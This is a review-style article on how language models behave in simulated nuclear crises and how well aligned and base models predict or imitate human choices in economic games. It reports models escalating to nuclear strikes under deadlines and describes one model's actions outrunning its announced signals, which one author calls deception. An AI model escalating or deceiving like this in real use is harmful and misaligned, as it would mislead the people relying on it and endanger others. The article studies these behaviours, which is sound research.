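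*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) proposes RLHF as the source of GPT-5.2's usual restraint, but acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove it. A better test would be to run the wargame on each checkpoint of an open lineage such as OLMo-3 or Tülu. If nuclear strikes mostly disappeared after supervised fine-tuning, learning to follow instructions would be the likelier explanation, provided that the fine-tuning examples contained little safety training. If the strikes mostly disappeared only after preference training, the case for safety training would be stronger. Researchers would also need to shuffle the list of actions and include a player that chooses at random, to avoid mistaking a preference for the last option for a preference for nuclear war.

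## Restraint under pressure in simulated nuclear crises

GPT-5.2 usually held back in simulated nuclear crises, but it became far more aggressive when the simulation had a deadline. Kenneth Payne reported this in February 2026 in *AI Arms and Influence* and proposed that RLHF raises a model's threshold for escalation without ruling it out. If so, a safety test that puts little pressure on a model could make it look more restrained than it would be in a crisis.

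### Twenty-one games between nuclear powers

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely resembling the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, stated what it intended to do (its signal) and then chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides acted at the same time.

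The models chose from 30 actions described in words. Each action also had a value that the models couldn't see.

| Value | Actions |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
| 0 | Returning all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven non-nuclear measures, from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear alerts, deployments, tests and threats |
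| 450 to 725 | Limited nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of an all-out nuclear attack |
| 1,000 | All-out nuclear attack on the capital and other cities |

The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a lead of 5 points won the game. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory won. To imitate the confusion of war, the simulation gave each nuclear action a 5 to 15% chance of being raised by one to three steps. Only the side that had acted knew about the accident, and no model told its rival.

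At least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%), all except the game between two copies of GPT-5.2. This figure may overstate how often models decided to use nuclear weapons, because it includes threats of an all-out attack and actions that reached the nuclear level only because of an accident.

No model ever chose even a symbolic concession. The mildest action they took, returning all forces to their earlier positions, made up 6.9% of choices. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may teach models to escalate but not to give in. However, the rules penalized giving in. A side that made a concession lost territory unless its rival backed down at least as far, and the scenarios included warnings that weakness would drive away allies or bring down the government. Avoiding nuclear war earned no credit in the scoring. A model trying only to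 win would rarely concede under these rules, so the result doesn't show what it would do in a crisis where peace had some value.

GPT-5.2's actions roughly matched its signals 75% of the time, Claude's 72% and Gemini's 50%. Payne describes Claude as a cunning deceiver because 70% of its actions with values between 200 and 500 went further than it had announced. Grouping the results by action exaggerates this pattern, since a very aggressive action is more likely to exceed whatever the model announced. According to the detailed description of each turn, a rival saw a signal only on the next turn, together with the action, so a model could use its signals to build a reputation but not to trick its rival on the same turn.

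### GPT-5.2 with and without a deadline

The win columns leave out games between two copies of the same model. The other columns count each side of those games separately, so each model has 14 results.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline | Reached limited nuclear use | Threatened all-out attack or went further | Reached all-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 12 | 9 | 0 |
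| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 11 | 4 | 1 |

GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% without a deadline to 75% with one. It reached the level of limited nuclear use in one of six results without a deadline and in all eight with one, and the average value of its actions rose from 78 to 200. Claude's average rose from 187 to 198 and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180, so the deadline hardly affected how aggressively they played.

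In one game, the side with more territory after 15 turns would win a mining concession. GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn. It acknowledged that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but wrote that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It then launched a limited strike and won.

GPT-5.2 never chose an all-out nuclear attack. In one game it chose several limited strikes (725) and in another a final warning (950), and the accident rule raised both to an all-out attack (1,000). Several footnotes in the paper describe these attacks as the model's choices. GPT-5.2 won both games on the turn of the accident, so luck may have contributed to two of its six wins in games with a deadline. Only Gemini deliberately chose an all-out attack, in a scenario with instructions to strike before its rival did.

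The change in win rate comes from only twelve games. If deadlines made no difference, a split at least this uneven in either direction would still occur about 6% of the time. The change in GPT-5.2's actions is more convincing, particularly because it lost all three games to Claude without a deadline and won all three games against it with a deadline.

### Does RLHF raise the threshold for escalation?

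Payne's reasoning resembles the earlier argument that rater approval makes models generous. A model rewarded for diplomatic and harmless answers may come to treat avoiding escalation as a goal in itself, even in a game where escalation wins. A deadline can then make defeat so certain that the model acts against this preference. In his account, the preference still has some influence even then. GPT-5.2 described its strikes as "strictly limited to military targets" and stopped short of the highest level of escalation.

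The explanation fits GPT-5.2's behavior, but as Payne acknowledges, outsiders can't rule out other causes. The restraint could also come from the base model or from some other part of training.

Claude's behavior counts against any general claim that RLHF makes models restrained. Claude had also been through preference training, yet it threatened an all-out attack or went further in nine of its 14 results, more than either of the other models. If preference training causes GPT-5.2's restraint, it must be through something particular to OpenAI's version. Like GPT-5.2, Claude never chose an all-out attack. Payne attributes this limit to RLHF in GPT-5.2 but to Claude's own strategic reasoning in Claude, and he doesn't explain why the causes would differ.

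Games with deadlines also used different scenarios from games without them. Games without a deadline were about keeping allies or about a rising power challenging a declining one. Games with a deadline were about winning a resource outright, surviving a coup plot, striking before an expected nuclear attack, or holding a vital territory. Models facing the expected attack were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that used nuclear weapons there was close to following instructions. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios. He mentions in the appendix that GPT-5.2 held back in the same first-strike scenario when the game didn't enforce a deadline. That would be a much better comparison, but the paper's tables don't include those games.

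A deadline also changes the incentives, as a known last round does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The rival can't retaliate after the final turn, and any territory gained on that turn may decide the winner. A model responding to these incentives would escalate late whether or not it had a trained preference against escalation. GPT-5.2's defections at the end of de Melo and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas fit this explanation. The explanation accounts for the late strikes but not for GPT-5.2's mildness in the longer games, all of which it lost.

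To test the two explanations, researchers could run each scenario with and without a deadline and include games in which GPT-5.2 is safely ahead near the end. If GPT-5.2 abandons restraint because it faces certain defeat, it should remain restrained when it is ahead. If it does so because no turns remain, it might strike even when ahead, to guard against a last-minute attack by its rival.

The leaders' personalities are another complication. The models played either a cautious president whose main concerns included avoiding war or an unpredictable premier with a high tolerance for risk and an "intuitive with bravado" style. Payne describes Gemini as a madman who used unpredictability as a strategy, but Gemini repeated that phrase in describing its own approach, so at least part of this behavior came from the prompt. Payne replies that every model played both leaders and kept its own style,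 but he gives no separate figures for the two roles.

### What such games can show about people

Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study nuclear escalation with wargames, responded in April 2026 with *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*. They argue that games between language models provide data about the models, not about people. Wargames exist to study human judgment under pressure, including how a group argues and which information it ignores. In their view, a game without people can't show how a crisis between human leaders would unfold, though it may help developers find and correct bad tendencies in their models. They would rather use models to write scenarios, help human players anticipate an adversary and analyze transcripts.

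They find it unsurprising that the models escalated. The best-known works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat to avoid one. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and mostly keep their doubts private. A model trained on public text would learn a distorted picture of how leaders think.

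This account attributes the aggression to the text that base models learn from. It is compatible with Payne's hypothesis, since preference training could restrain a tendency that the text created. Panda and Reddie seem to miss this, because they describe him as hypothesizing that RLHF makes models prone to escalate, nearly the opposite of what he wrote. Their own explanation is plausible but untested. It also doesn't explain why GPT-5.2 and Claude behaved so differently, since both presumably learned from much of the same literature.

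An earlier experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), did compare models with people, giving the same wargame to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and 107 national security experts in 21 teams. The players advised the US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. They first set rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-controlled weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players had to plan a response. No option involved nuclear weapons.

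GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 chose 8 about as often. This is limited evidence of similarity because there were only 21 human teams. For an action that half of them chose, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way, so the experiment could easily miss large differences. GPT-3.5 was 23 points more likely than GPT-4 to fire at the Chinese vessels, although both models had been through preference training.

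The president instructed the players to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, in that order. Unexpectedly, adding these instructions raised GPT-3.5's likelihood of firing at the vessels by 17 points. The model may have given the most weight to protecting American lives, which came first. A general instruction to avoid escalation won't necessarily restrain a model if another goal in the same prompt conflicts with it.

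Lamparth and colleagues also found that describing all the players as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths didn't significantly change the models' choices. This is only weak support for Payne's view that the leaders' personalities didn't determine his results, because in their experiment one model wrote the discussion for a whole team, and the simulated players rarely disagreed. A model that plays one leader may be more influenced by the role. GPT-3.5 did respond to its role in Phelps and Russell's dictator game.

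### Asking the same question five times

Jensen and colleagues asked models for advice on single decisions instead of having them play whole games. Their Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark, published in August 2026, contains 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country that received the advice and adding sentences about the threat it faced. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 answers.

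In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. All eight models chose the nuclear options much less often than the 40% expected from random choice. Their shares ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for GLM-4.7, both developed in China. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. No model recommended nuclear use in more than 1.9% of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

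These rates look very different from the 95% in *AI Arms and Influence*, but much of the gap comes from what each study counts. The benchmark counts answers, while Payne counts games in which at least one of many decisions reached the level of nuclear use. If each decision has a probability p of reaching that level and a game contains n independent decisions, then

share of games that reach it = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

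Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions. If only 2% of decisions led to nuclear use, about 47% of games would still include it at least once. His figures imply a rate of between 4% and 11% per decision, since they list 28 such actions before the final turn, out of roughly 650 choices, and the final turns could add at most 42. That rate is at least twice the highest in the benchmark, but far below 95%.

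Several differences could explain the rest of the gap. The benchmark has no opponent who might attack first, no territory to lose and no reward for acting more forcefully than someone else. It also counts a threat to destroy cities as a threat, while Payne's figure counts it as past the level of limited use. Most of the models are also different.

Both studies included GPT-5.2, so its results help test Payne's hypothesis. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and that a strategic nuclear strike was a possible response, GPT-5.2's share of nuclear recommendations rose by only 4.2 percentage points. A version that mentioned a limited strike instead of a strategic one had no significant effect on GPT-5.2. A stated threat to the country's survival therefore doesn't seem enough to overcome the model's restraint. The deadline, the opponent or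 the scoring probably had more effect in Payne's games.

The country receiving the advice affected the recommendations more than the added sentences did. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. These differences may reflect the countries' official nuclear policies rather than bias. When advising China, for example, models sometimes cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

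The answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, with agreement ranging from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 24% of cases, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Payne's tournament covered many situations but rarely repeated one, so some of what looks like a model's strategic personality could be chance. Consistency also doesn't imply restraint, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and recommended nuclear use most often, although it recommended no escalation in 58% of its answers.

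Restraint in a crisis didn't extend to every kind of nuclear policy. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it recommended against cooperating with arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A single peaceful disposition is hard to reconcile with both results. However, the listed options may have been too crude. When Jensen and colleagues let models reject them in a small follow-up, the models did so in 14 of 24 answers about arms control, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions.

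### Pressure over Greenland

The wording of a scenario can also put pressure on a model even when the scenario involves no nuclear weapons. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, a May 2026 study of a dispute over Greenland, had models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds. The models escalated much more often when the prompt presented a coercive American takeover as a real possibility. The study also reports how much each model changed on an index that combines escalation, broken commitments and norm violations.

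| Model | Ordinary prompt | Coercive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.061 | 0.077 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.066 | 0.135 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.082 | 0.162 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.073 | 0.207 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.053 | 0.206 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.089 | 0.213 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.073 | 0.233 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.065 | 0.248 |

All eight models became more aggressive under the coercive prompt, but by very different amounts. GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 scored almost the same with the ordinary prompt, but Kimi scored nearly twice as high as GPT-5.4 with the coercive one. Testing with only the ordinary prompt would have missed most of the difference between them.

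The models also affected one another, because each game combined several of them. If one threatened force, the others might build up their militaries in response, which counted as escalation even when a model was defending Denmark. The eight increases are therefore not independent confirmations. A more basic problem is that the researchers' own check labeled 317 of the 2,572 English games as likely mock runs, which used no real model, and another 70 as uncertain. Together these make up 15% of the games behind the main results, so the exact figures should be treated with caution.

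Claude Opus 4.7 changed the least, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had been quick to threaten all-out nuclear attack in Payne's games. The newer model may be more restrained, or Claude may escalate mainly when the rules reward it. Testing both models in both games would show which explanation is more accurate.

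## Aligned models as stand-ins for human players

Panda and Reddie's objection to wargames between language models applies to any experiment in which models take the place of people. Economists and psychologists run such experiments because simulated participants are cheap and available in any number. Most of these experiments use aligned models, which are the easiest to prompt. Some researchers ask a model to predict what a person will do next, while others have the model play the game itself and treat its choices as a sample of human behavior.

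### Predicting a person's next move

Shapira and colleagues compared 120 pairs of base and aligned models on 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of multi-round game. The participants had played against language models, but either didn't know this or knew only that it was possible. The last two columns show how many comparisons each type of model won.

| Game | What the person decided | Human decisions | Base | Aligned |
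|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Accept or reject a split of a sum that loses value each round | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | Whether to buy after a seller's message about quality | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | Accept a price, reject it or trade with someone else | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated two-option games | A move in the prisoner's dilemma or Battle of the Sexes | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |

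(In Battle of the Sexes, both players want to choose the same option, but each has a different favorite.)

Each model read the record of a game up to a human decision. Shapira and colleagues calculated the model's probability of accepting from the decision words alone, using the formula described earlier. In negotiation, the denominator also includes the probability of trading with someone else. They correlated these predictions with people's actual decisions, and the model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

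The analysis excluded pairs of base and aligned models that put too little probability on the decision words, as well as pairs in which both models had a correlation below 0.3. This left 235 of 480 possible comparisons, and base models won 213 of the 235. The comparisons are not independent, since 97 of them came from Qwen models, but aligned models had no consistent advantage in any model family.

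Prompt format doesn't explain the result. Base models won 5.0 times as often as aligned ones when both received plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both received the aligned model's conversational format. Their advantage was larger among bigger models. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation rose from 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters to 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. In the repeated two-option games, the gap rose from 0.04 to 0.11.

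The result reversed when people decided only once. Shapira and colleagues had 71 usable pairs for a set of 2,416 one-shot games, with about 93,000 human decisions. The aligned model predicted those decisions better in 57 pairs and the base model in 14. Aligned models came out ahead in all 12 types of game, including the prisoner's dilemma. They also won 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries, which involve no other player. The same reversal occurred within the longer games, where aligned models won 61 to 32 in the first round of bargaining but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round on.

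### What people endorse and what they do

Shapira and colleagues explain this pattern by distinguishing normative models of how people ought to act from descriptive models of how they do act. People in a long game often bluff and retaliate, and a model trained on raters' approval may give such moves too little probability. In a single decision, people have nothing to retaliate against yet, so their behavior is closer to what they endorse.

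The size of such a shift depends on the training. In theory, reward training that keeps a model near its starting point produces

trained probability of x ∝ base probability of x × exp(r(x) / β)

where r(x) is the reward for answer x, and a smaller β lets the model move further. Suppose a base model expects a person to reject a low offer 60% of the time and accept it 40% of the time. If acceptance earns one more point of reward and β is 0.5, the odds of acceptance rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. The trained model then expects acceptance 83% of the time, so its best guess has changed from rejection to acceptance.

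The example assumes that raters' approval of conciliatory answers also shapes a model's predictions about other people, which nobody has shown. The comparison also can't separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training, because the aligned models had typically been through both.

The one-shot results fit the explanation less well than they seem to. In those games, aligned models' predictions were closer to Nash equilibrium than base models' were (an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28). For these games, "normative" means what game theory prescribes. In a prisoner's dilemma, it prescribes defection, which raters would be unlikely to call cooperative. Post-training may have taught the models textbook solutions as well as socially approved conduct.

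Another possible explanation is that base models are better at continuing a pattern, such as a person's earlier choices. This could help in the repeated two-option games, where a person may keep making the same choice. It explains much less in bargaining. Accepting an offer ends the game, so everyone still playing has rejected every offer so far, and their earlier choices are little help in predicting who will accept next.

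### Twenty-six million responses

In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss with far more data. Their dataset, Psych-201, contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of behavioral experiments, most of which were not economic games. They scored each model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to each person's response, so a lower score is better.

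Post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families were worse than their base models at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average decline was 0.14 standard deviations for reasoning models, 0.11 for instruction-tuned models and 0.07 for models trained to process images. These effects are small by the usual conventions, but the decline from instruction tuning grew across Qwen generations, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, while the base models improved.

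Binz and colleagues found that post-training reduced accuracy, so the models' worse scores cannot come only from answers that vary less than people's do. Suppose 60% of people choose option A and 40% choose B. A model that gives A a probability of 60% gets an average score of 0.67 (lower is better), while one that gives it 95% gets 1.23. Both models are right equally often, because A is the best guess of each. The drop in accuracy means that post-training must also have changed which response the models gave the highest probability, as in the example of the low offer.

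Binz and colleagues found that aligned models did worse in every domain, whereas Shapira and colleagues found that they did better on lottery choices. This may be because the models saw different amounts of each person's history. Psych-201 contains transcripts of whole sessions, so a model has usually seen many earlier responses from the same person, while the lottery problems included no earlier responses.

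How well aligned models stand in for people also depends on how much people disagree. In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behavior, instruction tuning helped on questions where most people gave the same answer, and base models did better where answers varied. The advantage of tuning disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, on a scale where 0 means everyone agrees and 1 means all answers are equally common. For a question with two answers, that is a split of roughly 76% to 24%, and people are often split at least that evenly in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas.

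### Expecting too much altruism

A correlation can't show whether a model overestimates people's kindness, because it would stay the same if the model overestimated acceptance by 30 percentage points in every case. In *A publicly available benchmark for assessing large language models' ability to predict*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2025) gave four chatbots the instructions from 106 dictator experiments in 12 countries and compared the levels of the predicted choices with the real ones. GPT-4 and GPT-4o correctly predicted that some people keep everything, some aim for equality and some give everything away, but both overestimated altruism and underestimated self-interest. Bard and Bing failed to capture even the general pattern.

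*Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people gave 30.6% on average in 94 standard dictator experiments, while GPT-4 predicted 42.4%. The table covers the 41 experiments with a full record of choices.

| Choice | People | GPT-4's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 34.7% | 22.3% |
| Give half | 25.9% | 15.7% |
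| Give everything | 8.5% | 21.6% |

GPT-4 gave away about half as a dictator in Polachek and colleagues' experiment, but here it underestimated how many people do so. It was therefore not simply assuming that people would act as it does. (When GPT-4 gave one figure for a range of gifts, the researchers spread it evenly across the range, which may have lowered the estimate for equal splits.)

Capraro and colleagues suggest that the optimism about cooperation comes from either the training text or RLHF, but they can't tell which because they didn't test a base model. In *Decoding GPT's hidden "rationality" of cooperation* (2023), Bauer, Liebich and colleagues found the same optimism in a GPT model that also cooperated more than people did. All these models are now several generations old.

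### Playing in people's place

Bin Tareaf tested whether groups of models behave like groups of people. Copies of each of twelve downloadable models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, a ten-round public goods game and one-shot bargaining games. The table compares their behavior with published human results, in percent.

| Player | Dilemma: cooperation | Public goods: first → last contribution | Ultimatum offer |
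|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20–50 | 50 → 15 | 40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95 | 15 → 0 | 49 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85 | 50 → 50 | 50 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 100 → 100 | 22 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 100 → 100 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 100 | 57 → 79 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 40 → 48 | 60 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7 | 50 → 89 | 50 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100 | 50 → 99 | 22 |
| Phi-3 mini | 83 | 53 → 79 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 100 | 54 → 78 | 51 |
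| Llama 3.1 8B | 94 | 55 → 97 | 47 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 73 | – | 20 |

No model's cooperation rate in the dilemma fell within the human range. Ten models were above it, and two were close to zero. The range comes from averages across many experiments, and some groups of people fall outside it, but the nearest models were still 13 and 23 points away.

The exact rates depend on how the game is presented. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of two actions, Qwen3-14B's rate fell 58 points to about 27%, which is inside the human range. A researcher who used only that order would have concluded that the model plays like a person.

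In the public goods game, eight of the eleven models with complete data started close to the human level of contributions, but none ended there. People usually contribute less as the game goes on, but only Qwen3-32B did so, and seven models contributed more. A simple program that contributes if others do came much closer to the human pattern, with contributions falling from 48% to 7%. The option to punish free riders raises contributions among people, but it lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare.

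People also adjust to who they are playing with. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, human cooperation roughly halved when partners changed, while the Qwen, Gemma and Falcon models hardly adjusted. The other two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi, cooperated more when partners changed, with Phi's rate rising from 28% to 50%. Averaged over the two conditions, Phi cooperated 39% of the time and people about 42%, so the average alone would have made Phi look human even though it responded to changing partners in the opposite way.

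The prompts may have contributed to these results. They listed the cooperative action first, and the version with changing partners omitted the record of a particular opponent's moves. Liu and colleagues found that a long record often lowers cooperation, so Phi may have been reacting to the missing record rather than to the change of partners. The experiment also seems to include only one 100-round run per model and condition.

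Models can behave more like people in one-shot games than in repeated ones. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave three small instruction-tuned models 121 games that more than 500 people had played at a festival in Barcelona. Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 40% of the time, compared with 48% for people, and both tended to cooperate in the same games. In Bin Tareaf's repeated dilemma, the same model cooperated 94% of the time.

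How closely Llama matched people depended on how the researchers obtained its answers. When Llama only named its choice, its cooperation looked almost random. The human pattern appeared clearly only after the researchers guided Llama through reasoning steps and used a Qwen model to filter out illogical answers. Their preregistered predictions for games that people have not yet played will be a better test of whether the method works elsewhere.

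### Too kind, too selfish or too uniform

Cera Palatsi and colleagues write that when models and people differ, models typically cooperate more. This describes GPT-4's predictions about dictators in the dictator game, the even splits that many chatbots choose, and most small open models in repeated dilemmas. If it held in general, models would be "hyper-prosocial", and researchers could correct for this by adjusting the models' answers downward.

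But the exceptions are too large for such a correction to work. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2025), Llama 2 was forgiving and Llama 3 was exploitative, while GPT-3.5 also cooperated more than people did. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in Affonso's games, and newer models mostly defect in one-shot dilemmas when prompted to maximize their own points.

A high cooperation rate isn't always a sign of prosocial behavior. The Qwen model in Cera Palatsi and colleagues' experiment cooperated more than people did (57% against 48%), yet it mostly followed Nash equilibrium. In some of the games, cooperating was the selfish choice, and people often failed to cooperate in those. In Bin Tareaf's tests, Qwen3-4B never cooperated in the dilemma but always contributed everything to the public good, so neither "too kind" nor "too selfish" describes it in both games.

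The uniformity of aligned models is a more general problem than their kindness. Cera Palatsi and colleagues describe five types among the human players, including 30% who tried to come out ahead of their partner and 17% who always cooperated. Averages hide such differences. If 40% of people always cooperated and the rest never did, both players would cooperate in every round of a ten-round game in 16% of random pairs. Two copies of a model that cooperates at random 40% of the time would almost never do so, although the average cooperation rate is the same.

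Current frontier models also produce too little variety when they predict people. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on economic games, personality surveys and related tasks, and examined seven of the best more closely. Among those seven, the predictions of the six general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, had only 53% to 70% of the human standard deviation. Post-training may not cause the whole gap. Even a good forecaster's best guesses for each person will vary less than the people do, because much of what distinguishes them is unpredictable.

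### Base models, personas and human data

Switching to a base model is the simplest way to improve predictions of a person's moves in a long game. This is possible only when the developer has released the base version, and it makes predictions worse in one-shot games. It also doesn't solve the problem of getting a model to play like a person, since several of the base models in *CoopShift* cooperated almost always or almost never.

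Adding personas to prompts does little to improve predictions. Binz and colleagues added participants' age, gender, nationality, education and other details, and the effect on predictions of individual responses ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations. When Shapira and colleagues told models to be selfish, fair or emotional, base models still won more than 90% of the comparisons with aligned models. When models play games themselves, a persona can change their behavior too much. In Bin Tareaf's dilemma, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3-8B went from always cooperating to never cooperating when given a self-interested persona.

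Fine-tuning on human decisions has better support and shows that post-training doesn't have to make models less like people. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on tasks that were not in its training data. In Huang and colleagues' tests, Centaur's predictions had 93% of the human spread, but it ranked only 18th of 20 at predicting individuals. It also answered 38% of questions from an economics contest correctly, compared with about 96% for the best general-purpose models.

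Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 650,000 examples of human behavior. Predictions of how a whole population would respond improved by 46% to 63%, and predictions for individuals improved by 4% to 12%. The training and test examples didn't overlap but came from the same sources, so these gains may be smaller for unfamiliar experiments.

A cheaper repair is to describe how real participants behaved in earlier experiments. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, had a language model rate participants on traits such as how sharply they cut contributions after others behaved badly. They gave these ratings, with the evidence behind them, to a second model that played in new versions of the game. They scored the results as

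score = 100 × (D_guess − D_model) / (D_guess − D_human)

where each D is a distance from the human results: D_guess for an uninformed guess, D_model for the simulation and D_human for a second sample of people. A score of 0 is therefore no better than guessing, and 100 is as good as repeating the experiment with new participants.

The simulated public goods games scored −1.0 without any description of the players, and between −8.7 and 18.6 with three general-purpose collections of personas. The trait that worked best, withdrawing after others' bad behavior, raised the score to 65.5 on its own. Adding every other trait the researchers could identify brought no clear further gain. Many models in Bin Tareaf's games lacked this trait, since their contributions didn't fall over time as people's do.

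The profiles have to come from a similar game. When Na and colleagues applied a profile from a money-request game to the public goods game, the score fell to −68.0, far worse than with no profile. Within the money-request game, the best profile raised the score from 12.2 to 73.5 when the researchers pooled games with similar rules, but simulations without a profile were more accurate for each specific set of payoffs. The method could therefore reproduce the overall mix of human choices and still mislead a researcher about how people would respond to a particular change in the rules.
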